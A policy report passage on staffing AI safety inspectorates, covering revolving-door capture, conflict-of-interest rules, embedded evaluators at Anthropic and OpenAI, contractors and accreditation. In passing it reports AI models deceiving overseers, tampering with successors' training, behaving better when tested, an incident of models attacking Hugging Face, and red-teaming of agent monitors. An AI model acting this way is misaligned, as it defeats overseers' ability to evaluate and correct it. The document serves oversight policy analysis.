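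The supporting tests are therefore important. One excludes the firm that hired the examiner and covers other firms in the same ZIP code, on the theory that people choose jobs largely by location. Examiners favoured those firms too, by about 5 percentage points with the fullest controls. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the authors call this somewhat stronger evidence of capture, because it does not depend on an examiner's liking for one firm. Examiners were also most lenient in years when firms were hiring. Those who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their old universities, while those who stayed did not.

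The ZIP code result is the most worrying for AI. An evaluator could work for any of the leading developers, and several have offices close to AISI in London or to CAISI's office in San Francisco. If evaluators go easy on every company that might hire them, a rule that keeps them away from one future employer won't help much. The financial temptation is also greater than it was for patent examiners. A new patent attorney earned perhaps 1.5 to 2 times as much as an examiner, whereas average pay at developers is 8 to 22 times the midpoint at government AI bodies.

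But evaluators have less freedom than patent examiners. They usually work in teams, and a colleague can rerun a test or try it on another company's model. I would expect leniency in judgement calls, such as how long to keep trying to draw out a dangerous ability before recording a low score.

### Financial regulators and credit analysts

Research on finance gives less cause for concern. Tabakovic and Wollmann's review of earlier work reports that studies comparing US states or periods tended not to find capture among bank examiners. Those comparisons are coarser than the patent study because they cannot show whether a particular examiner favoured a particular bank.

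Lawyers often leave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American securities law, to represent clients before it. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 789 notices of such plans from former SEC staff over five years, as Chicago Booth reports. Yet deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that law firms defending companies against the SEC hired its harsher prosecutors. This supports the optimistic account, but the finding concerns the lawyers' overall records, so it does not rule out favours to a particular defendant.

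Two studies of credit-rating analysts, who work for private agencies, give mixed evidence. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) found that analysts gave higher ratings to companies they later joined, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Kempf (2015) found a similar bias in another group of analysts, who were nevertheless more accurate overall. An inspectorate might reasonably accept that trade-off, because a very good inspector with a slight bias towards one company could find more faults than a neutral but weaker one, especially if somebody else inspects that company.

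AI testing resembles the SEC's work in that developers want people who can break a model's safeguards, and testers can prove their skill by doing so. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. AISI's testers therefore have a career reason to look hard for vulnerabilities. That reason is weaker at CAISI while it withholds its results on American models.

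### Who has moved between AI companies and government

Most of the technical specialists known to have moved went from companies into government. Irving led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined AISI, and Jade Leung came to AISI from OpenAI. Transformer reported that Simon Möller left Google for the EU AI Office's safety unit. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety in mid-2026, once led work on aligning models at OpenAI.

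A 2026 job advert from the AI Security Institute says colleagues will include alumni of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. The job is on a team that studies whether tests of AI models can be trusted, and it may involve reviewing developers' safety claims before the developers decide whether to deploy a model. A recruit who came from one of these companies could review the work of former teammates.

Inspectors hired from developers know where to look, but they may also bring a developer's assumptions. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving blames his "AI lab blinders" for underrating research outside companies. He was not seeking a job, so no conflict-of-interest rule would have caught this. These assumptions are a reason to hire people from elsewhere as well, such as Jan Brauner, who came to the AI Office from Oxford and the research organisation RAND.

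Some specialists move between public bodies. Friederike Grosse-Holz left AISI for the AI Office, and at least two of the Office's staff went to AISI in 2025. These moves spread expertise without giving anyone a reason to please a developer.

The best-known moves from government to developers involve leaders and advisers. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, stepped down in early 2025 and later became Anthropic's head of "beneficial deployments". Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister when Britain set up what became AISI, has taken roles at Anthropic and Microsoft. George Osborne, a former chancellor, works for OpenAI. None of them tested models as their job, so their moves are weak evidence about whether evaluators are lenient toward future employers. Irving, who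 advised on testing, left to start a nonprofit.

Departing evaluators could also do harm by taking knowledge with them. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy has argued that officials who carry detailed knowledge of AI policy into a company can weaken the government's position later. The Federal Select Agent Program publishes its checklists, so a former inspector can reveal few secrets about what inspectors will ask. But an AI evaluator may know the questions in an unpublished test, and a developer that had them could train its model to pass. The inspectorate would have to replace those tests whenever someone left for a developer, although it has to replace them fairly often anyway.

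### Two appointments that went wrong

Matt Clifford helped to build the taskforce that became AISI and advised the prime minister on AI. In September 2026 he joined Anthropic to run its relations with governments outside North America, and planned to keep chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science. ARIA held a commercial licence with Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, the responsible government department had reviewed the arrangement and agreed safeguards, including that he would stay out of any ARIA business that might present a conflict.

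The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called Clifford's dual role at ARIA and Anthropic "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what protected ARIA's independence. Clifford announced his resignation from ARIA five days after joining Anthropic, but agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. There is no evidence that he did anything improper. The safeguards may have worked, but they did not satisfy the committee, and an inspectorate that relied on similar ones could face the same criticism.

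In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department picked someone else while Burns was still joining. Transformer, however, reported that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, told the commerce secretary that many people believed this hostility was the motive. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of the appointment.

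Whatever the reason, other researchers will have noticed. Someone who gives up shares in a developer to take a government job gives up a lot of money for very little if they lose the job within a week because of where they used to work.

### Why shares are different from a salary

Owning shares in an inspected company creates a more direct conflict than past or possible future employment there, because the inspector's own findings can change the shares' value, even if no one at the company knows who the inspector is. A former employer no longer pays the inspector a salary, and a future employer might pay one only if it decides to make an offer.

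Suppose an evaluator still owns $4 million of stock in a developer, a tenth of what Fore expected the average Anthropic employee to have after the company's IPO. If a critical report delays a new model and the share price falls by 5%, the evaluator loses $200,000 that a favourable report would not have put at risk. That loss is slightly more than the highest salary CAISSI advertised in February 2026.

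An evaluator who owns shares in one developer still has a conflict of interest if barred from inspecting that company. A damaging report on OpenAI could raise the price of Anthropic's shares, so an Anthropic shareholder has a stake in how strictly the inspectorate treats Anthropic's rivals. New rules that apply to all developers could also affect the share price. To avoid these conflicts, an inspectorate has to ask recruits to sell their shares in every frontier developer.

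People sometimes give up such wealth. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher turned whistleblower, gave up his equity to leave the company. But a recruitment policy cannot count on many people doing this.

### The rules at the three bodies

AISI, the AI Office and CAISSI all come under general rules for public employees, which legislators did not write with AI fortunes in mind. In outline, the main ones are:

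| | While in the job | After leaving |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (British civil service rules) | Staff declare shares that their official position could benefit, and the department can tell them to sell | Some staff need approval for a new job for up to two years, and approval can come with a waiting period |
| EU AI Office (EU Staff Regulations) | Staff may not keep interests in companies under the institution's authority if these could impair their independence | Officials must report new jobs for two years, and the institution can forbid those that conflict with its interests; similar duties can apply to contract agents |
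| CAISSI (US federal ethics law) | Staff may not work on matters that affect their own finances, or those of an employer with whom they are negotiating | Staff may not represent a new employer before the government on specific matters they handled; senior officials face further limits for a year |

American ethics regulations generally bar recruits from working on matters involving a company that employed them in the past year, unless the agency authorises it. The rules on leaving government mostly restrict what former officials do for a new employer, and do not usually stop a CAISI tester from joining a developer whose model they have just tested.

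Applicants learn little about the conflict-of-interest rules they would face. AISI's advert covers pay, vetting and the Civil Service Code, but does not mention shares, recusal or later jobs. The European Commission says only that its posts "will be subject to rules on conflicts of interest". A researcher with several million dollars in shares would want to know much more before applying, and an inspectorate could easily tell them.

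Rules also depend on senior officials taking them seriously. Public Citizen's *How Industry Insiders Are Running the Department of Commerce* found apparent conflicts of interest among more than a quarter of President Trump's senior appointees at the department, which houses CAISI. Public Citizen is a campaign group, and an apparent conflict is not proof of misconduct.

### What the safeguards cost in recruits

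Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt. When Sovereign AI, a British government unit, appointed Suzanne Ashman as its managing partner, it published *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026). The process involved more than 60 candidates and took three months, which would be too slow for many AI researchers, but a declaration does not require a long competition. Disclosure leaves the conflict in place and is mainly useful for helping managers decide who should work on which inspection.

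**Recusal**, which means staying out of a particular case, rules out a much larger share of an inspector's work in AI than in biosafety. An American inspector who avoids one of 230 registered organisations can still inspect more than 99% of them. If an AI inspectorate covers five developers, an evaluator who avoids one misses a fifth of the work, probably the part they know best. A sensible compromise would let recruits suggest general lines of questioning about a former employer while colleagues run the tests and sign the report. Even then, recruits may owe the company a duty of confidentiality.

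**Divestment** is the most direct way to deal with the conflict of interest that shares create. It costs the inspectorate little, but the recruit can lose large future gains, and shares in a private company may be hard to sell. American law reduces the burden by letting some officials who must sell postpone capital gains tax if they reinvest in approved assets. Other governments could do the same, and could also give recruits a few months to sell, keeping them off developers' cases until they have sold.

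**Cooling-off periods** that are long and unpaid put off more candidates than any other safeguard. An AISI employee on £105,000 who could earn OpenAI's London average wage of £791,000 would lose £686,000 by waiting a year, even if they found another job at their old salary. That is more than six years' pay at AISI, before counting equity. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that such restrictions can deter talented people from joining a regulator, and add that the hope of a better job later may make staff work harder. They do not think their results alone justify a ban.

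The inspectorate could pay departing staff while they wait to join a developer. If 15 of AISI's technical staff left for developers each year, paying each of them £105,000 for a year's wait would cost about £1.6 million, or 2.4% of AISI's annual funding. A six-month wait would cost half as much and might be enough, since unpublished tests and confidential details about rival models lose their value quickly. A shorter wait would also leave less time for the leavers' skills to go out of date.

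A waiting period does little to stop the hope of a future job from influencing an inspector, which can happen years before any offer. To limit this influence, an inspectorate needs a second person to check judgement calls and a different team to repeat tests occasionally. It could also offer secure jobs to people who want to stay. Under the AI Office's fixed-term contracts, even investigators who love the work have to think about their next employer.

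## Could private contractors carry out AI inspections?

Contractors could do much of the technical work in an AI inspection, but a public body would still have to appoint them, check their results and act on what they find. A contractor is an outside firm, nonprofit or individual that does inspection work without joining the regulator's staff. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in late 2026 to let outside assessors work inside their offices, and outside testers have found weaknesses in both companies' safeguards. But the companies choose the assessors, decide how much they see and can remove evidence from the assessors' reports.

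### Outsiders in pathogen regulation

Pathogen regulators mostly use outsiders for advice and daily supervision, and keep inspection for their own staff. The Netherlands, for example, accredits biosafety officers who work for the laboratories. An officer who is on site every day can correct a bad habit long before an inspector would see it. Accreditation shows that officers are qualified to notice problems, but it doesn't guarantee that they will report the laboratory that pays them.

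Canada makes laboratory staff mainly responsible for understanding the risks. This makes it easier for its Centre for Biosecurity to leave up to three years between visits to a level 3 laboratory. The arrangement makes sense where scientists know their own pathogens better than any inspector. The government can suspend or revoke the licence of a laboratory that neglects this responsibility.

HSE consults expert committees on science but not on regulation. For example, the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens advises on how hazardous a microbe is, while HSE's inspectors decide whether a laboratory has broken the law. This works because the inspectors are microbiologists who can understand the advice and notice when it doesn't fit a case.

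Singapore's Biological Agents and Toxins Act requires a high-containment laboratory to get a certificate from a private, government-approved certifier before it can work with the most dangerous agents. The certifier checks the building and its equipment, including airflow, filters and alarms, but the government decides whether the laboratory may hold the pathogens.

Singapore has contracted out the part of lab inspection that is easiest to measure. Two competent engineers who test the same filter should get nearly the same result, and if they don't, a third can repeat the test. AI evaluation has few measurements that can be checked this way.

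### Why outside testers wanted to work inside companies

Until recently, outside testers usually got brief access to a model that was nearly ready for release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged for outside teams to examine the model's abilities, including its ability to carry out cyberattacks, plan laboratory work and deceive its overseers.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests come too late. Its argument has three parts. A model can do serious harm while only the company's staff are using it, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on company procedures that a tester who sees only the model cannot check, such as whether monitoring covers every copy of the model.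 Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

Apollo's main example is an incident in which OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The problem arose well before the model was final, so no test of the final version could have caught it. HSE involves its inspectors early in new high-containment buildings for a similar reason.

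An embedded assessor is a member of an outside evaluation body who works at an AI developer with access close to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to admit them, and his rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea.

### METR at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that tests how well AI models can work on their own and assesses the resulting risks. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

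Anthropic chose METR but does not pay it. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), METR gets its money from individuals, charities and government bodies such as AISI. METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, which closes a loophole because many of those employees are now rich.

METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has given up any right to veto them. The company can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, adds that METR may publicly describe the redactions and argue that one was unjustified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

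These rights mattered within three weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, it could redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than the categories in its October announcement. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

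A report on this subject probably could not have avoided redactions, because the best evidence that AI is speeding up a company's research is likely to be a description of that research, which competitors would want to read. A public inspectorate would also have to protect trade secrets, but its staff could see the full evidence and compare it with what they had seen at other developers. Most readers of the report have to trust METR's judgement about the redacted evidence, much of which METR said had several plausible interpretations.

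METR's companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows what inside access can add. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Anthropic also pays evaluators. In September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, more than twice AISI's annual funding. Anthropic will pay Accenture, though it said pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic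 is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture as a whole can meet the second condition, because even if it received Anthropic's entire $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of its revenue of roughly $70 billion. But the specialists at Faculty would depend on the contract far more, and they would have to write any unwelcome report. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and talking to Hugging Face and others. Its evaluators other than METR get less access and narrower rights to publish.

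### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four bodies on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own subject:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known scale |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts | One assessment agreed, another on monitoring planned |
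| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Continuing collaboration |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can read their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. It will also get selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce must ask for anything else, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

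OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI pays for computing and equipment, but Transluce and its staff accept no other payment. They can take a dispute about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask for non-public information to be removed. Transluce cannot publish any results, however alarming, about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use, though Apollo thinks some of the most severe risks arise there. Only the board committee will receive the complete findings.

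Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its own limits essential to the pilot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes more of the pilot's terms. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, but it can have confidential evidence removed. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal.

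The rule on conversations would seriously weaken a laboratory inspection. HSE's researchers learned from interviews why people skipped safety steps that their written procedures required, and few employers would volunteer to confirm such accounts. An AI assessor may hear that a team rushed a safety test to meet a launch date but find no document that proves it. The rule exists because an employee can be wrong or have a grudge, but a public inspector would deal with that by questioning other people and asking for records.

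OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A delay gives it time to fix a vulnerability before attackers read about it, but could also postpone bad news until after a product launch. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, so it has at least recognised that its assessors belong to the same job market as its staff.

Goodfire, by contrast, writes its reports mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an assessor that its client might buy still has an unusually large version of the conflict of interest that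 inspectors face when they hope for a job at the company they inspect.

Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks OpenAI may well have met its separate commitment under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI and Transluce intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027, which will show whether the restrictions were specific to the pilot or are what OpenAI prefers.

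### How resident nuclear inspectors differ

Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners whom banking regulators station inside large banks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations resident inspectors, who are federal employees, at each nuclear power plant, usually at least two per plant. The plant must give them office space and the same immediate access to the site as a regular employee, and staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. Inspectors generally have to move to another plant within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they watch.

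| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Resident nuclear inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them? | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and approves each person | The regulator |
| Who pays? | METR, from donations and grants | Transluce, though OpenAI covers computing and equipment | The regulator, mostly from compulsory fees on the industry |
| What may they see? | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Selected models, tests and records | Whatever a regular plant employee can reach, and more on request |
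| What can stay out of public reports? | Set categories, or any non-public information in the November research report | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Security details and trade secrets, with the regulator deciding |
| Who can end the access? | Anthropic | It ends after six weeks unless OpenAI agrees to more | The regulator |

METR can see nearly as much as a nuclear inspector, but it lacks comparable legal backing. A nuclear plant that shut out its resident inspectors would risk its operating licence, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access at any time and lose mainly its reputation for openness. That loss might be large for a company about to sell shares to the public, but investors may care less about openness once they have bought the shares.

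The AI arrangements are also thinly staffed. Six assessors at a company of 5,300 people is about one for every 880 employees, while two inspectors at a nuclear plant with 800 workers would be one for every 400. The comparison is crude because METR doesn't need to examine the work of most Anthropic employees, but a nuclear plant also changes far less from month to month.

### How governments buy expertise

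Governments can hire the same kinds of specialists without leaving the choice to developers. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. These experts can come from a scientific panel of up to 60 members, who must be independent of AI providers. The panel can also alert the Commission when it suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU, and the alert can prompt a formal evaluation.

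The Commission's legal powers back any expert it appoints. It can request access to a model, including its source code. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, 3% would be about $2 billion. If OpenAI refuses Transluce's requests for access, the only consequence is an embarrassing paragraph in a report.

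The Commission also buys evaluation work by tender. In 2025 it invited bids for technical help with AI safety, worth about €9 million in total. The work covered risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, along with software for testing AI agents. That is about a fifth of the €46.5 million the AI Office started with. Contractors can build tests while the Office waits for recruits to pass the entry exam, but its own staff must write the specifications and check that the finished tests measure the right things.

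In the United States, the Commerce Department's AI-testing centre built a chemistry benchmark with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. A benchmark is a good thing to buy from a contractor because the government can test it before relying on it, run it on many models and ask independent chemists to check the answers. The main difficulty is again who else the contractor works for. Meta, which develops large AI models, bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025. An agency in that position would want to keep some questions secret from its supplier, or at least write a few of its own.

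Governments also pay outside evaluators through grants, as AISI does with METR. A grant supports expertise that the government can draw on later, and it lets the evaluator choose its subjects. Unlike a contract, it does not oblige the evaluator to examine a particular developer by a particular date.

### What contractors do well

Private bodies can set their own pay. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, about seven times what CAISI receives from Congress in a year. If METR spent it all on staff, it could employ nearly 160 people for a year at what Anthropic spends per employee, excluding equity. Much of the money will go to computing and other costs, but METR can still make an exceptional engineer a competitive offer without asking a legislature to change the civil service pay scale.

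Private contractors can also start quickly. METR's team had access to Anthropic about a month after Amodei's pledge, and Transluce planned to begin work at OpenAI within weeks of announcing its pilot. The EU AI Office's latest applicants will wait until 2027 at the earliest to start. But part of the contractors' speed comes from already having a team. A contractor that had to recruit six new evaluators would compete with other employers for the same people.

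Private contractors' skills are current because they test new models all the time. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported similar results at OpenAI, where one METR employee worked with a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit.

METR is also willing to criticise the companies that give it access. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but said Anthropic's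 report did not adequately support it and expected Anthropic to revise the report. This is close to what an inspector does with a laboratory's risk assessment. A lawyer checking for missing sections would probably not have caught the miscounted answer.

### Where contractors fall short

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR cannot be a meaningful check because it is too close to the company, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. As evidence of closeness, Gyges cites METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

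The May review is evidence that these ties don't make METR timid. But METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion both then and in November, so nobody has yet seen what happens when an assessor thinks a model is too dangerous to keep training. METR could say so publicly but could not order Anthropic to stop, and Anthropic could end METR's access before the next assessment.

This dependence also affects unpaid work. An evaluator needs access to the newest models to maintain its reputation and attract donors and recruits. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies provided their most capable internal models and then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. If an evaluator embarrassed these companies, fewer of them might participate next time. Because METR is funded by donations, it would not lose a fee, but it could lose access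 to the models it studies.

Contractors do not create many new experts either. METR started within the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, who has since worked at CAISI. Faculty has worked for AISI and will now test models at Anthropic. Six METR staff and six from Apollo together equal between about a third and just over half of the staff that CAISI's budget would probably cover. If governments and developers both rely on contractors, they will bid for the same few hundred people and also pay the contractors' overheads. Borrowing staff from their employers for a fixed period would draw on the same people, but it could put them under the regulator's direction.

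Giving more outsiders inside access also creates more opportunities for theft. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models in March and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. More confidential material stays on a developer's systems when assessors work on the developer's laptops, as METR does at Anthropic.

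A government that relies on contractors can also lose the ability to judge them. The American aviation regulator let Boeing employees carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, an international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the regulator knew too little about the flight-control software involved to assess it independently. The APHIS inspectors who depended on CDC colleagues to inspect CDC's own laboratories had a milder form of this problem. If the Commerce Department's AI-testing centre lost its few engineers, it could still commission an evaluation, but it would have no good way to tell whether a well-written report reflected thorough testing.

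AI makes such judgements harder because experts do not agree on how to measure the most serious risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that talk of auditing is premature. There is no settled method for finding out whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and good scores on existing tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them. If assessors rely on evidence nobody else can see, other researchers cannot find their mistakes or turn their methods into a standard. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, likewise told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

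Cotra's objection would apply to public inspectors as well, because a government evaluator has no better method for detecting a scheming model than METR does. But a public inspectorate could see the evidence from every developer and try each new method on all of them, whereas a private assessor working at one company may not be allowed to tell assessors at other companies what worked.

### Accreditation and public appointment

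Governments could remove much of evaluators' dependence on clients by accrediting them and appointing them to developers. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

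Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so it cannot show which mattered most. It does show that auditors can report much more honestly when the factories they inspect no longer choose and pay them.

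For AI, the government could accredit evaluation bodies, assign them to developers, pay them from a compulsory levy and have its own staff repeat a sample of their tests. It could also bar them from selling other services to the developers they assess. Since 2002, American law has similarly barred accounting firms from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. Under such a rule for AI, Goodfire would have to choose between helping OpenAI's researchers and assessing OpenAI for the public.

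Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire have different specialities, so a government could not easily swap one for another. It could still rotate teams between developers every year or two and decide for itself which risks each team should examine. The law would also have to give assessors a right of access. The EU's AI Act does this for experts appointed by the Commission, but neither Britain nor the United States has done so.

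It is hard to decide what to accredit while the methods are unsettled. No government can yet ask an evaluator to show that it measures a model's loyalty correctly, as Singapore can ask a certifier to show that it measures airflow correctly. It would make more sense to start with working conditions. Transluce will describe its pilot using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluators' minimum operating conditions. A regulator could turn similar conditions into law by setting the access an assessor must have, the conflicts of interest it must avoid and the reasons a developer may give for a redaction. It could add requirements for particular tests as researchers learn which ones work.

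The repeat checks would need skilled public staff. Software could rerun some standard tests, but a person would have to decide whether an assessor had stopped too soon or missed a better explanation. AISI could probably do this now if it had the legal authority. The Commerce Department's much smaller centre would struggle to check the work of four assessors at OpenAI alone.

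## Could governments borrow inspectors from companies, universities or other regulators?

Governments already borrow inspectors, and the practice works best when one regulator lends to another. A secondee is someone whom one employer lends to another for a fixed period. Secondees from regulators are already trained as inspectors, and they return to an employer that has no competitors. Universities and nonprofits can also lend useful specialists to AI bodies. Frontier developers employ more of the right people than universities or nonprofits do, but their staff would have to inspect their own employer or its rivals.

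### The Northern Ireland inspection

HSE regulates laboratories in Great Britain but not in Northern Ireland, where the Department of Agriculture, Environment and Rural Affairs (DAERA) licenses work with dangerous animal pathogens. DAERA borrows HSE inspectors under a written agreement, which HSE (2025) described in a letter to the department. The HSE inspectors accompany a DAERA inspector, compare the laboratory with the licensing conditions and give advice. They have no enforcement powers in Northern Ireland. If they find a major failure, they can help DAERA word a notice that requires improvements or prohibits the work, but only DAERA can issue it.

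Two HSE inspectors visited the Agri-Food and Biosciences Institute (AFBI) at Stormont, near Belfast, from 2 to 4 December 2025. AFBI's licences had expired a year earlier, and DAERA had extended them so that work could continue. The visit was supposed to help DAERA decide whether to renew them. The department had asked HSE to judge the laboratories by the guidance that applies in Great Britain.

AFBI's staff told the inspectors that they were testing for highly pathogenic avian influenza and Newcastle disease, another serious bird disease, in a level 3 laboratory, although both viruses require level 4. (These levels are specific to animal pathogens and reflect the danger to livestock, so a level 4 laboratory for bird flu is not the same as one for Ebola.) According to HSE's *CEMHD8 Risk Ranking Inspection Report*, AFBI had no level 4 laboratory, regularly found bird flu in the samples, and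 apparently had neither virus on its licence. HSE advised DAERA that the testing "should stop immediately".

The inspectors found another problem because they happened to arrive during an outbreak of bluetongue, a virus that midges spread among cattle and sheep. On 30 November, samples from an abattoir had revealed two cases, and tests on the rest of the herd found 42 more. DAERA expected to send AFBI between 3,000 and 4,000 samples from about 20 farms. On the second day of the visit, HSE learned that AFBI was testing these samples at level 2, although the virus requires level 3 and the site had level 3 laboratories. The inspectors added the rooms used for this testing to their visit and concluded that the work could release the virus into the environment.

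Noticing that a virus is missing from a licence does not require advanced scientific training. DAERA should have been able to do it, but it was not a disinterested checker because it sponsors AFBI, a public body that does this testing on its behalf. The department was licensing a laboratory whose results it needed during an outbreak. Consultants who reviewed AFBI for DAERA had reported in February 2025 that it carried out its main functions effectively and efficiently, but this was a routine organisational review, not a safety inspection. HSE provided independence as well as expertise in microbiology.

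DAERA's own inspector also had to miss part of the visit because of the outbreak. HSE briefed him in full before giving AFBI any feedback, which was sensible because only his department could act on the advice.

### What DAERA did with the advice

DAERA's *Bluetongue* (2026), a timeline of the outbreak, records that AFBI was still producing preliminary results on suspected bluetongue cases on 8 January 2026, three weeks after HSE's letter. AFBI may have moved the work to a level 3 laboratory by then.

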